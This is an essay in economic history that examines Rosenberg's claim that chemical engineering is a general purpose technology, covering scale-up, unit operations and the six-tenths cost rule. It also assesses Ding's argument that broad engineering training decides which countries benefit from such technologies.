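# Rosenberg on chemical engineering as a general purpose technology, and its use in arguments about AI

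## General purpose technologies and the work of chemical engineers

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in *Chemical engineering as a general purpose technology* (1998) that chemical engineering can usefully count as a general purpose technology, even though it is a university discipline and not a machine. Much of the economy uses such a technology, which keeps improving and prompts further invention in the industries that use it. People who write about AI cite the case because many of them consider AI a general purpose technology too. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has used this history to argue that countries gain most from such technologies when they train many engineers to apply them, and he extends the argument to the United States and China.

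Rosenberg's description of chemical engineering as a general purpose technology has some official acceptance. The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists "the chemical engineering discipline" alongside steam engines, electricity and the Internet. Economists abbreviate the term as GPT, which is unrelated to the "GPT" in ChatGPT.

### What makes a technology general purpose

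Most writers start from the definition that the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg gave in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a 1992 working paper published as a journal article in 1995. By this definition, a general purpose technology has three features. It spreads to most sectors of the economy. It keeps getting better and so, in Jovanovic and Rousseau's restatement, keeps lowering costs for its users. It also makes research and design more productive in the industries that adopt it, which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call application sectors. They call this third feature "innovational complementarity", meaning that an advance in the general technology raises the return on the users' own inventions.

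The electric motor shows why the third part matters. Before electrification, a steam engine or water wheel turned long overhead shafts, which drove the machines by belts. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) describes how factory owners at first simply added motors to this arrangement, with each motor turning a section of shafting that drove a group of machines. In the 1920s, firms building new plants increasingly gave every machine its own motor. Better motors made it worthwhile to redesign the factory, but someone still had to do that work. The gains went well beyond saving energy. Without shafts to support, buildings could be lighter and have a single storey, machines could stand in the order in which the work passed through them, and a manager could rearrange one department without stopping the rest.

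Total factor productivity in American manufacturing (output relative to the combined inputs of labour and capital) grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth quickened in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a cause common to all of manufacturing. David and Wright attribute only part of the change to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had also ended, real wages had jumped, and employers had other reasons to reorganize work.

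Economists disagree about how strict the definition of a general purpose technology should be. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, set six conditions, including that the technology has no close substitutes. That condition rules out the felt-tipped pen, which the historian Alexander Field had offered as an example of a technology with a general purpose but trivial effects. Their definition also doesn't require productivity growth, so a technology can qualify without a visible jump in productivity statistics.

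### Why the using industries invest too little

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg worry mainly that a market economy will do too little of the complementary work. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose ten industries use electric motors, and redesigning its factories would cost each industry $10 million and save it $8 million. Each redesign would also enlarge the market for motors, giving motor makers a reason to design better ones, which would be worth $1 million to each of the other nine industries. The total benefit of a redesign is therefore $17 million, but only $8 million goes to the industry that pays for it, so its firms leave their factories alone. If all ten industries redesigned their factories, each would spend $10 million and receive $17 million, including $9 million from the other industries' redesigns.

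The motor makers have the same problem, because part of the value of a better motor becomes profit for the firms that use it. Uncertainty makes the problem worse by giving makers and users some reason to wait for each other. A firm that lays out a factory around today's motors has to guess how motors will perform and what they will cost over the life of the building, while the makers have to guess which designs their customers will build around.

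Slow adoption does not prove that this is happening. David and Wright argue that factories took so long to electrify largely because the old steam- and water-driven plants still worked and were not worth scrapping. Waiting for a serviceable plant to wear out can be sensible.

### From the flask to the plant

In the chemical industry, the work of adaptation belongs to a separate profession. Chemists find out that a reaction works and under what conditions, and chemical engineers work out how to run it by the tonne, safely and at a price customers will pay. In *Innovation in the Chemical Processing Industries*, the industrialist Ralph Landau and Rosenberg (1991) insist that the engineer's work does not follow from the chemist's. They write that simply enlarging the laboratory's tubes and retorts is "often physically impossible and hardly ever economically sensible". They describe chemical engineering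 as mechanical engineering applied to chemical production, and deny that it reduces to applied chemistry.

Scale-up is the move from laboratory to industrial volume, and heat is usually the first difficulty. *Applying Scaling Laws in Process Engineering* (American Institute of Chemical Engineers, 2019) explains that when an object grows without changing shape, its surface area grows only as its volume to the power two-thirds. A 10,000-litre reactor with the same shape as a one-litre flask is about 21.5 times as wide and has about 464 times the surface area, but it holds 10,000 times as much. Each litre therefore has less than a twentieth of the wall area through which to lose heat. A reaction that only warms the flask can run out of control in the reactor unless the engineer adds cooling coils, pumps the contents through an external cooler or feeds the ingredients in slowly.

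Mixing gets harder too. In a turbulent tank the blending time depends on the stirrer's speed, so the large tank's stirrer would have to turn as fast as the flask's to blend in the same time. At the same speed, stirring power rises with the fifth power of the stirrer's diameter, while volume rises only with the cube, so each litre in the large tank would need about 460 times as much power. Nobody pays for that much power, so the large tank mixes more slowly. If the reaction is faster than the mixing, the ingredients meet in the wrong proportions and form by-products that the chemist never saw in the flask.

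The type of flow also changes. Water moving at ten centimetres a second through a tube five millimetres wide flows in smooth layers, but at a metre a second through a pipe half a metre wide it is turbulent. Turbulence changes both the pressure needed to pump the water and the rate at which it picks up heat from the wall.

Chemical engineers also have to consider cost. A chemist can use an expensive solvent once and throw it away, but in a plant the engineer has to recover the solvent, recycle unreacted material, and decide whether a taller column or more heating is the cheaper way to reach a given purity. Landau and Rosenberg call the work "inherently economic" for this reason.

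An early milestone of chemical engineering was the Haber–Bosch process, which makes ammonia using nitrogen from the air. Fritz Haber had a bench apparatus producing ammonia in 1909. Carl Bosch's team at the German company BASF then had to build reactors that could hold hot hydrogen at about 200 atmospheres, which ruined ordinary steel. The first plant did not open until 1913.

### Unit operations

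The idea of unit operations unites chemical engineering, which would be a collection of separate trades if every product needed its own solutions. Unit operations are the physical steps that recur in many processes, so engineers can study them once for all of those processes. The National Academies' *New Directions for Chemical Engineering* (2022) credits the idea to Arthur D. Little, who in 1915 chaired MIT's visiting committee for the subject.

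Oil refining and sugar making look about as unlike as two industries can. Many of their steps nonetheless match.

| Unit operation | In an oil refinery | In a sugar factory |
|---|---|---|
| Heat exchange | Hot products leaving the plant warm the incoming crude | Steam warms the raw juice |
| Settling | Salty water sinks out of the crude | Lime and impurities sink out of the juice |
| Boiling under vacuum | A column separates the heaviest oils | Pans thicken the syrup |
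| Crystallization | Chilled lubricating oil throws out wax | Thickened syrup throws out sugar |
| Filtration | Filters take the wax from the oil | Filters recover juice from the lime mud |

Oil refineries and sugar factories use vacuum vessels for the same reason. Heavy oil breaks down and sugar browns when boiled at ordinary pressure, and lowering the pressure prevents both by lowering the boiling point. The chemistry differs, because a refinery cracks large molecules into smaller ones, while a sugar factory only extracts the sugar already in the beet or cane.

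An engineer who changes industries carries over methods of calculation. For a heat exchanger, the basic relation is

Q = U × A × ΔT

where Q is the heat transferred per second, A the area of the surface between the two fluids, ΔT the average temperature difference across it, and U a coefficient for how easily heat passes. Suppose an oil stream must receive a million watts across a difference of 40 degrees, and U is 500 watts per square metre per degree. The exchanger needs 50 square metres. Suppose next that a sticky syrup coats the tubes and halves U. The same duty now takes 100 square metres. The equation has not changed, and neither has the knowledge that fouling will be a nuisance. The new value of U is what the engineer has to look up or measure.

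An engineer with this training could "mix and match" operations as a product required (*America's High-Tech Triumph*, Invention & Technology). The National Academies call chemical engineers "agnostic to the material used" and say they work in the food, pharmaceutical and semiconductor industries, among others. The profession's price lists follow the same scheme. In *Process Equipment Cost Estimating by Ratio and Proportion*, Whitesides (2012) sorts evaporators, filters, crystallizers and dryers by type, not by industry.

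None of this shows how often engineers actually made a move as big as the one from oil to sugar. Landau and Rosenberg document a transfer between more closely related industries, in which American firms learned large-scale continuous processing in oil refining and then applied the same skills to other chemical production. Such transfer matters for the underinvestment problem because an industry that can hire people who already know how to filter, dry and distil has less to work out at its own expense.

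### The six-tenths rule

Engineers also carry a common way of estimating what a larger plant will cost. Under the six-tenths rule, cost rises with capacity to the power 0.6:

cost of new plant = cost of old plant × (new capacity ÷ old capacity)^0.6

If a plant making 100,000 tonnes a year costs $100 million, its capital cost is $1,000 per tonne of annual capacity. Two to the power 0.6 is about 1.52, so a plant twice the size would cost about $152 million. That is 52% more in total, but 24% less per tonne, at $758. A plant ten times the size would cost about $398 million, or $398 per tonne.

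Landau and Rosenberg state the rule more loosely, writing that capital costs rise by only 60% of the increase in capacity. Taken literally, this is a different formula from the power law. The difference is small for a doubling, where the literal version gives $160 million, but for the tenfold plant it gives $640 million, well over one and a half times the power law's figure. The literal version also implies that cost per tonne can never fall below 60% of its starting level, whereas under the power law it keeps falling. The power law is the form to use, and both Whitesides and a university textbook chapter, BCcampus' *Purchased Equipment (PE) Cost*, give it.

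Large reactors are hard to cool but cheap to build for their capacity, because a vessel's wall area grows more slowly than its volume. A tank's cost depends mostly on its wall, while its usefulness depends mostly on its volume. The Dow Chemical researcher Mark Jones demonstrates this with folded paper cups in *Why Big Always Wins*. A sheet with four times the area makes a cup that holds eight times as much, so matching the big cup with small ones takes twice the paper and eight times the folding. If cost depended only on wall area, it would rise as volume to the power of two-thirds, close to the rule's exponent of 0.6.

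The 0.6 rule is for first estimates, since actual exponents vary widely. BCcampus gives 0.30 for a horizontal steel tank and 0.85 for a multi-stage air compressor. In its worked example, a 0.8-cubic-metre crystallizer costs $35,000, and the estimate for a 3-cubic-metre one is $65,100 with the crystallizer's own exponent but $77,400 with 0.6. For whole plants, lecture slides in Seoul National University's *Estimation of Capital Costs* put the exponent between 0.5 and 0.85, with an average of 0.6 and an error of 25 to 50%. *Capital Cost Scaling Methodology* (Zoelle and Kuehn, 2019), a guide for a US government energy laboratory, adds that prices can jump at particular equipment sizes and that the two plants must be as alike as possible.

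Bigger plants are not always better, either. AIChE's *Will It Cost Less to Scale Up or Number Up Your Process?* (2021) describes the alternative, "numbering up", in which a firm builds many small units. This suits raw materials that are scattered and expensive to collect, such as sewage sludge. Weber and Snowden-Swan, in *The economics of numbering up a chemical process enterprise*, estimate that a small plant turning such waste into oil would cost $166,300 per barrel of daily output for the first copy and $15,800 for the 1,500th, if each doubling of experience cut costs by 20%. With a 10% cut, the 1,500th would cost $54,740, and they call their starting costs highly uncertain. Jones's reply to such arguments is that the early copies must also pay for themselves, or nobody will build the later ones.

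Landau and Rosenberg raise a more basic problem with treating the rule as a simple reward for size. Larger plants usually have better designs, which engineers could work out only after long experience running somewhat smaller ones. The savings from scale and from improved technique therefore occur together and are hard to separate in the figures. A firm with the money and the market for a plant ten times larger may still have to wait until someone knows how to build it.

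## Rosenberg's argument that a discipline can be a general purpose technology

Rosenberg's chapter appeared in *General purpose technologies and economic growth* (1998, pp. 167–192), edited by the economist Elhanan Helpman, and was reprinted in a 2009 selection of Rosenberg's work. Many of the other chapters are growth theory, but this one is a history of chemical engineering as a university subject. Its sections cover the subject's relationship to chemistry, its emergence, the role of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the rise of petrochemicals.

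David and Wright summarize Rosenberg's thesis as saying that the rise of chemical engineering in the United States "may be usefully viewed as a GPT" (general purpose technology). This is a fairly modest claim, since it recommends a way of looking at the history and does not rank a discipline above steam or electricity as a purer case. David and Wright use the phrase "a GPT of a higher order" for the dynamo. They are struck by how far Rosenberg stretches the concept. Other economists had already counted forms of organization, such as mass production, as GPTs, and he extends the concept to the way a society organizes knowledge.

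### How MIT made a discipline

In 1888 MIT began teaching a degree course called chemical engineering (Course X). Lewis Norton, an industrial chemist, assembled it mostly from existing subjects in chemistry and mechanical engineering, and few students wanted it. In 1902 MIT hired William Walker to reorganize the course. Walker had just spent two years as the business partner of Arthur D. Little, a consultant. Cohen (1996), in *The Early History of Chemical Engineering*, thinks Walker's idea of teaching by unit operations came more from the partnership's work with industrial clients than from any book. Walker was teaching that way by 1905, ten years before Little coined the term "unit operations".

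Walker's colleague Arthur Noyes, who had a doctorate from Leipzig, hoped instead to turn MIT into a university for basic science on the German model. In 1903 he opened a research laboratory of physical chemistry and paid half the cost himself. Walker wanted students to learn from the problems companies had, including materials, costs, markets and safety. Students increasingly chose Walker's field, chemical engineering, over chemistry. In the five years to 1909, MIT awarded 65 degrees in chemical engineering and 82 in chemistry. Over the next five years, it awarded 132 and 50.

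Walker also tied the subject to industry. In 1908 he founded a laboratory that took research contracts from companies. In 1916 he and a younger colleague, Warren Lewis, started a practice school that sent students into working plants, where MIT staff supervised them. Walker, Lewis and William McAdams published *Principles of Chemical Engineering* in 1923. According to Cohen, it was the first textbook to treat unit operations quantitatively, so that a company engineer could design equipment to meet a specific target. By then a committee of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, chaired by Little, had recommended unit operations as the core of the subject everywhere. In 1925 the institute published a list of fourteen institutions whose courses it considered satisfactory.

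### From gasoline to plastics

Oil refining gave the new discipline its first big industrial problem. Courts had broken up the Standard Oil Company in 1911, and the successor companies did little research. After the First World War, as Americans bought cars, those companies could not make enough gasoline. Standard Oil of New Jersey set up a development department in 1919 and hired Lewis as a consultant.

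Refiners had to keep stopping their furnaces to clear out coke, the solid carbon that hot oil leaves behind. Lewis set out to make refining continuous and automatic. By 1924 he had introduced vacuum stills, which avoided the coking, and MIT rewrote its courses to include the new designs. Invention & Technology reports that the average gasoline yield rose from 18% of crude oil in 1914 to 36% in 1927. That period begins five years before Standard hired Lewis, so the figure does not measure his contribution.

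In 1927 Standard gained access to the research of the German chemical company I. G. Farben and needed people who could exploit it. Robert Haslam, who ran MIT's practice school, took fifteen MIT staff and graduates to Baton Rouge, Louisiana. The research centre they set up later introduced fluid catalytic cracking, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products and became a major source of propylene, a raw material for plastics. When Standard, Shell, Dow and Union Carbide began making chemicals from oil shortly before the Second World War, they had to work out continuous processing again, this time with worse corrosion and more toxic waste. *Implications for Energy Innovation from the chemical industry* (Arora and Gambardella, 2009) reports that half of American organic chemical production was based on oil and natural gas by 1950, and 88% by 1960.

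Landau and Rosenberg explain the American lead partly by geology. Around 1900 the United States had its own oil industry, while Britain, France and Germany had essentially no oil. American engineers therefore learned early to run large continuous plants, and the skill stayed useful long after the original reason for learning it had faded. Economists call this path dependence. Landau and Rosenberg add that oil made this development possible but did not guarantee that it would happen quickly.

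### Was it an American invention?

Cohen disputes the usual account of the discipline's origins and names Landau and Rosenberg among those who tell it. Many writers credit the idea of unit operations to George Davis, an English consultant who lectured on chemical engineering in Manchester in 1887 and published a handbook in 1901. In this account, Britain ignored Davis, and Americans took up his idea some twenty years later. Cohen doubts that Davis had the idea at all, because he only described which boilers and stills suited which job, much as a manufacturer's catalogue would. Unit operations became a method of design only when engineers had measured how equipment performed under a range of conditions, and Cohen argues that nobody had done that research before the 1910s.

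Cohen also rejects the claim that the United States came first. The Central Institution in London, later part of Imperial College, announced a chemical engineering course in 1884, though it dropped the name within five years and employers were not especially interested in the graduates. John Hinchley was teaching by unit operations in London from about 1910, only a few years after Walker started in Boston. Cohen adds that in 1940 the British professional institution had 761 members and the American one had 2,255, nearly the same number per head of population.

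Cohen is more convincing about Davis than about parallel development. He suspects that Hinchley knew of Walker's courses, so teaching in London may have followed Boston's example. The membership figures are a poor comparison because the American institute kept out young engineers and most academics until 1931. Imperial offered no undergraduate course in the subject between 1911 and 1938, so London could have matched MIT's syllabus while training far fewer people.

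Still, the American story has less independent support than the number of writers repeating it suggests. Ruttan's *The Role of the Public Sector in Technology Development* (2001) calls the discipline's emergence "a distinctly American phenomenon", and Arora and Gambardella call it "a distinctly American achievement", but both cite Landau and Rosenberg on MIT.

The outcome of this argument does not affect whether chemical engineering is a general purpose technology, because a discipline that began in two cities at once would be just as general.

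### Selling the same plant many times

Chemical producers got much of the knowledge from specialized engineering firms, which design and build plants for many clients and often license the process too. Two of the earliest, Universal Oil Products and M. W. Kellogg, first served oil refiners. Before the Second World War, chemical companies typically designed their own processes and hired outsiders for jobs such as piping and electrical work. After the war, they increasingly bought complete plants. Landau and Rosenberg, citing a 1968 article by C. Freeman, report that specialist contractors engineered, procured and constructed nearly three-quarters of major new plants in the 1960s.

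A chemical company built a given kind of plant only for its own needs, while an engineering firm built it repeatedly for clients working under different conditions. The firm could therefore fix one plant's problems in the next, so later clients got better designs than earlier ones. They also got the unwritten knowledge needed to keep a plant running.

The arrangement also eases the underinvestment problem that worried Bresnahan and Trajtenberg. Suppose a better process costs $20 million to develop and saves $5 million for each plant that uses it. A producer with two plants would lose money by developing it. But an engineering firm that licenses the process to ten single-plant producers for $3 million each collects $30 million, and each producer still saves $2 million.

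Landau had a stake in this story because he co-founded a chemical engineering firm in 1946 and ran it for 36 years. Arora and Gambardella reach much the same view, although Arora had also written with Rosenberg. They argue that Western Europe could switch from coal to oil so quickly because American firms, especially specialist ones, were ready to supply the technology, and because crude oil was available from the Middle East. In Britain, the share of organic chemicals made from oil and gas rose from 9% in 1949 to 63% in 1962.

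The three-quarters figure shows who built the plants, which is not quite the same as how far the discipline had spread. A contractor building its twentieth ethylene plant spreads one design. After the oil shock of 1973, growth slowed and many producers turned to specialized plastics that each needed their own process. A single design then served fewer clients, and the engineering firms' role shrank. The discipline didn't decline with them, because the producers needed chemical engineers of their own.

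### The argument in premises

The history supports an argument with three premises:

1. Many industries used the methods of chemical engineering.
2. The methods improved as people used them.
3. The methods made innovation in those industries more productive.

If all three hold, the discipline did what a general purpose technology does, and it is reasonable to call it one.

The first premise is true of industries that process materials in bulk. Oil, chemicals, synthetic fibres, food and paper all used the methods, and Cohen adds nuclear power. The premise is doubtful if "many industries" has to mean most of the economy. Invention & Technology lists steel, aluminium, rubber and glass among the industries in which the chemical industry plays a crucial role, but that mostly shows how widely other industries use chemical products. An insurance company, for example, has plastic chairs but doesn't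 use the methods of chemical engineering, while it does use electricity and computers in its own work. Chemical engineering is therefore a weaker case than electricity or computers on breadth.

The second premise is the best supported, and some of the best evidence for it comes from Rosenberg's critic, Cohen, who traced Hinchley's course through the Imperial College calendars. Students learned to design evaporators and condensers in 1911, and by 1919 they were learning coefficients for heat transfer from steam to liquids and between liquids. Research supplied these coefficients, and better ones reduced the need to build expensive pilot plants. By 1965 Imperial had replaced unit operations in its list of research groups with "transport processes", a more fundamental treatment of how heat, matter and momentum move. Improvements also came from the discipline's users, as when what Lewis learned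 from his vacuum stills at Standard Oil went back into MIT's teaching.

It is much harder to show that the discipline made innovation more productive. There are good individual examples, such as the fluid catalytic cracking process that Lewis and his MIT colleague Edwin Gilliland developed with Standard's engineers, and McAdams's work helping Du Pont build the engineering capability it needed to manufacture nylon. But American firms also benefited from cheap oil, a huge home market, factories undamaged by the Second World War, and German knowledge. Ruttan describes how American companies obtained German patents during the First World War, and how the US Army then helped Du Pont bring over German documents and staff. Towards the end of the Second World War, the Army sent teams of chemical engineers and executives to write detailed reports on the German industry.

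Some of Ruttan's evidence supports Rosenberg's argument, though. Du Pont and Dow could not make effective use of the patents they acquired in the First World War, so written knowledge was evidently not enough. Until the early 1950s Du Pont was also better at improving processes and products than at discovering new ones, as one would expect if engineering was the American strength. But this evidence does not separate the contribution of chemical engineering as a discipline from other causes.

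Industry may also have influenced the discipline more than the discipline influenced industry. Arora and Gambardella say the universities' main contribution was to train students and to "institutionalize the learning being created by firms". If firms learned first, the discipline looks partly like a result of industrial progress. I think this objection matters less than it seems to.

Knowledge that had stayed inside a refinery became general once MIT turned it into a course, because people who would never work for Standard Oil could then use it.

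### Is the list getting too long?

David and Wright worry that the concept of a general purpose technology "may be getting out of hand". They doubt that history has been long enough for so many separate revolutions, and suggest that some of the proposed general purpose technologies are branches of deeper ones. In their account of American manufacturing in the 1920s, they treat continuous chemical processing as "tributary" to electrification, alongside Ford's assembly line and automated materials handling. Chemical plants used electrical relays for control, and many needed purchased electricity to run on a large scale.

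The worry about double counting has some force, since someone who credits the growth of the 1920s to electricity and then credits part of it to chemical processing counts the same gains twice. But David and Wright say they chose this ranking for brevity and thematic unity, so it is not a finding about chemical engineering. Dependence on electricity can't disqualify a technology either, since computers depend on it completely. Bekar and colleagues prefer a longer list because they want to study how general purpose technologies interact, which is impossible if each era may have only one.

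### Technology or principle?

Another objection is that chemical engineering is too abstract to be a technology. Bekar and colleagues distinguish general purpose technologies from general purpose principles, which people use to develop many technologies. For example, mechanical advantage is a principle, while knowing how to make a lever that exploits it is a technology. Because chemical engineering covers how heat and fluids behave, it might seem to count as a principle.

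Their own example of biotechnology suggests a reply. Understanding the genetic code was a principle, and it became a general purpose technology when researchers learned to cut DNA at a chosen point, separate the fragments and join them. Chemical engineering changed in a similar way. The observation that many industries filter and distil is close to a principle, and the 1923 textbook gave engineers the data and design methods to build a filter or a still for a particular job.

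Bekar and colleagues' definition of technology also supports Rosenberg's argument. They define technology as knowledge, specifically the ideas behind activities that create economic value. Machines embody that knowledge, and so do skilled people and organizations. Lipsey and his co-authors count the factory system as a general purpose technology, so a candidate need not be a machine. Read strictly, though, Bekar and colleagues' definition changes Rosenberg's claim slightly, because the technology is then the knowledge of how to design process plants, and the discipline is the institution that teaches and improves it.

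### The six conditions

Chemical engineering does well on most of the six conditions that Bekar and colleagues set.

| Condition | Chemical engineering |
|---|---|
| Develops together with supporting technologies | Yes: pumps, heat exchangers, control instruments |
| Makes further inventions possible or affordable | Yes: catalytic cracking, large-scale nylon production |
| Typically helps transform economy and society | Yes, through fuels, fertilizers and plastics, though chemistry shares the credit |
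| Has no close substitutes | Disputed |
| Has uses across most of the economy | Partly: mainly the process industries |
| Starts crude and grows more complex | Yes: from Davis's descriptions to mathematical design |

The condition about substitutes is the hardest to satisfy. It requires that no other combination of technologies could do the job, but a chemist working with a mechanical engineer was an obvious alternative to a chemical engineer. Cohen says employers were content with that pairing before the discipline had any special expertise to offer, and German firms kept to it for decades. The pairing could produce remarkable results, such as the commercialization of ammonia synthesis at BASF by a team under Carl Bosch, whom Ruttan describes as mechanical engineers.

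Rosenberg's defenders can answer that Bosch's team had to work out the chemical engineering for itself, because nobody, whatever their profession, could have built the plant without knowing how to contain, heat and separate materials at scale. That answer works if the general purpose technology is the knowledge, and Landau and Rosenberg do call the Haber–Bosch process the first great milestone of chemical engineering. But if BASF was doing chemical engineering in 1913, the technology was not distinctly American, and a country could have it without a separate profession. If only the profession counts, the technology had a substitute and fails the condition.

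## Ding's argument that engineering training decides who benefits

Rosenberg described chemical engineering as a general purpose technology. Ding (2021) asks why some countries gain more than others from the same technology, and uses chemicals as one of his cases. *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* is his Oxford doctoral thesis and an early version of his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

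Political scientists have usually answered the question with leading-sector theory, which holds that a country becomes the leading economy by dominating a new, fast-growing industry early and collecting monopoly profits until its rivals catch up. In an interview with the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding gave British cotton and German chemicals as examples of leading sectors. He thinks the theory is wrong and that diffusion, the spread of a technology after its invention, is what matters. The two theories differ on four points.

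| | Leading-sector theory | Diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When growth comes | Soon after the breakthrough | Decades later, when many industries have adapted |
| What gives a country its advantage | Inventing first | Adopting widely, wherever the invention came from |
| Where productivity grows | In a few new industries | Across most of the economy |
| Which institutions help | Research universities and industrial laboratories | Broad engineering training, common standards, close ties between universities and industry |

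A review of the book for the IMF (2024) gives the example of the electric generator, which dates from 1871, decades before American industry widely electrified.

Ding considers Japan the most damaging case for leading-sector theory. By the 1980s Japanese firms dominated much of consumer electronics and semiconductors, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. But Japan's total factor productivity growth fell from 2.4% a year between 1983 and 1991 to 0.2% a year in the 1990s. Ding argues that although Japan led in making electronics, the United States was better at spreading computers through the rest of its economy because the United States trained more people in computer engineering. The crash of Japan's stock and property markets around 1990 is another possible cause of the slump.

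Ding calls the institutions that matter for diffusion "GPT skill infrastructure". These are the education and training systems that widen the pool of engineers able to apply a general purpose technology and that standardize good practice. A firm mostly needs competent engineers who can fit a known technique to its product, rather than brilliant inventors. Standards help engineers in one firm use what another firm has learned. American machine builders, for example, benefited from common specifications for parts such as screw threads. A single firm had little reason to pay for setting standards, since most of the benefit went to others, so professional associations took on the work. This is one practical answer to the underinvestment problem that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described.

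### How Ding's claim differs from Rosenberg's

Ding draws on Rosenberg's history but differs on what the general purpose technology is. Rosenberg says it is the discipline of chemical engineering. Ding's candidate is chemicalization, the spread of chemical processes into industries such as food, glass, metals and oil refining, and he treats the discipline as the institution that spreads it.

If the discipline is the technology, as Rosenberg has it, then a country that trains many chemical engineers has already gone a long way towards spreading it. Ding's claim is that training engineers helps cause the spread, and this could be false. A country might train thousands of chemical engineers while its glassworks and food factories carried on as before, or train very few and still adopt chemical processes quickly by buying finished plants from abroad. The number of university departments is therefore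 evidence of diffusion in Rosenberg's sense, but only of a possible cause of diffusion in Ding's.

Ding draws only part of this argument from Rosenberg's chapter. In his section on chemical engineering, he cites the chapter for the role of American universities, especially MIT. For Germany he cites other writings by Rosenberg, including pages 195 to 199 of a second work from 1998. Those pages cannot be from the chapter, which ends on page 192.

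### Germany's chemists and America's engineers

In 1913 Germany made 140,000 tons of dyestuffs, over 85% of the world total, while the United States had seven dye firms in 1914. German universities produced about two-thirds of the world's chemical research in 1890, according to the figures Ding uses. If leading-sector theory were right, Germany would have gained the most from chemistry.

Ding argues that the United States gained more than Germany because dyes were a small part of what chemistry could do for an economy. The larger gains came when oil refiners, food processors and makers of glass, ceramics and metals adopted chemical processes. He also questions how much inventing first contributed to success in either country. British firms introduced the first aniline dye processes, and German firms then made them profitable. Until about 1930, American companies built up their chemical industry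 largely by importing and adapting European technology. Du Pont opened one of the country's most advanced chemical laboratories in 1903, and one of the staff's main tasks was to judge which outside inventions were worth acquiring.

American universities taught chemical engineering early and centred it on unit operations, so engineers in different industries learned the same methods and vocabulary. In Germany, chemical engineering became a distinct academic subject only after the Second World War. German universities did not teach their chemists engineering, so employers had to train them, and chemical companies kept chemists and mechanical engineers in strictly separate roles. Ding says that, as a result, German firms were more secretive, communicated less with each other, and failed to exploit what their processes had in common.

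Rosenberg and Steinmueller (2013), in *Engineering knowledge*, support this account of the universities. They studied agriculture, aviation and chemicals, and found that American universities added to knowledge and developed new ways to spread and exploit it. They consider chemical engineering the most conspicuous case of American leadership in a new engineering subject, at a time when the country was far from the scientific frontier. Their earlier working paper, *Engineering Knowledge* (2012), explains that this was difficult because much engineering knowledge was empirical and practical, and fitted poorly with the aims of university teaching. Universities also needed the users of that knowledge to pay for the work and test designs. MIT's dealings with Standard Oil fit that description well. Rosenberg co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent confirmation of his earlier history.

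Britain fits Ding's argument less easily. Ding reports that Britain had more accredited chemical engineers per capita than the United States between the wars, yet unit operations never caught on there to the same degree. He blames weak links between British colleges and industry, which limited the spread of technical knowledge. He adds that British engineers began standardizing their work more than a decade after the Americans.

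This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If the number of engineers does not predict which country does well, the links with industry have to explain the difference, and Ding's comparison does not measure them. Without a measure, it is too easy to assume that any country that did badly had weak links.

### A secondary test

Ding treats chemicals only as a "secondary test" of his theory, because the wider gains from chemistry came after 1914, by which time the United States had already overtaken Britain. He credits that earlier rise to machine tools and to the mechanical engineers and machinists who used them. In 1907 American industry used more than twice as much machine power per hour of work as British or German industry. The number of American engineering schools grew from six in 1862 to 126 by 1917, and in 1906 the country had about ten times as many engineering students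 as Britain.

In a footnote, Ding accepts that one could regard chemical engineering as an extension of mechanical engineering into chemistry, and Landau and Rosenberg describe it in much the same way. If they are right, a country with a strong supply of mechanical engineers would have had a head start in chemical engineering. The two cases then partly test the same American advantage, so the chemical case adds less evidence than it first seems to.

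Ding also uses a figure from *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2019), which estimated productivity growth in 38 American industries. The chemical industry accounted for only 7% of US total factor productivity growth in the 1920s, although it employed 40% of all research scientists at the start of the decade.

Economists calculate an industry's share of productivity growth by multiplying its share of the economy's value added by its own productivity growth, then dividing by productivity growth in the whole economy. If an industry makes up 3% of the economy and its productivity grows by 5% a year, it contributes 0.15 percentage points. If productivity in the whole economy grows by 2% a year, the industry accounts for 7.5% of the total. An industry can therefore improve very quickly and still contribute little because it is small.

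The 7% figure is good evidence that the chemical industry was not the main source of American growth in the 1920s, which counts against leading-sector theory. But it does not measure what chemical engineering contributed. When Warren Lewis's vacuum stills raised a refinery's output, the gain was counted under oil, and gains from better processes in food or paper were counted under those industries. Diffusion theory implies that most of the gains should be in these other industries, so Ding would expect a low figure for chemicals. The figure would also be low, however, if chemical methods had made little difference anywhere. Bakker and colleagues estimated how far electricity raised productivity in other manufacturing industries, and a similar estimate for chemical methods would be a much better test.

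### Other explanations for the American lead

The American lead in chemical output seems to have come too early for training to be its main cause, though chemical engineering may have extended it. By Ding's account, the United States was already making more synthetic chemicals than Germany by 1913, despite its tiny dye industry. MIT had awarded fewer than 200 chemical engineering degrees in the previous ten years, and the first quantitative textbook on unit operations did not appear for another decade.

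The size of the American market is a better explanation for the early lead. Landau and Rosenberg quote a historian who described the American attitude before the First World War as building a large plant first and looking for customers afterwards. They infer that the market must have been big enough and growing fast enough to make this sensible. Later, as the industry moved to oil, the most economical plant often made more than even the largest Western European country could use. Under the six-tenths rule, a plant a quarter of the size costs about 74% more per tonne of capacity. A German company would have faced that extra cost however well its engineers were trained.

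America's early access to oil mattered too, and European firms had built their skills and training around coal. Ding mentions natural resources as one of many explanations for the American rise, but reasonably limits his thesis to comparing theories based on technology. In the chemical industry, though, oil and training are very hard to separate, because MIT developed much of its teaching by solving refinery problems. Interwar Britain had chemical engineers but little oil and a smaller market, so its slow progress fits the resource explanation as well as it fits Ding's.

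Germany's Haber–Bosch process is the clearest evidence that a country could do without the discipline of chemical engineering, even for the hardest scale-up of the period. German industry had been getting ammonia as a by-product of the coke ovens that served iron and steel, and the supply was limited. BASF replaced this source by making ammonia with nitrogen from the air, which is practically unlimited, and it had no chemical engineering profession to draw on.

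The BASF example doesn't refute Ding's theory, which is about how widely a technology spreads, not who achieves the first breakthrough. BASF was rich enough to put chemists and mechanical engineers together on one enormous project and teach them what they lacked, which a small glassworks could not do. Settling the question would require evidence of how quickly glass, food and paper makers in each country adopted chemical processing, which a comparison of university courses cannot provide.

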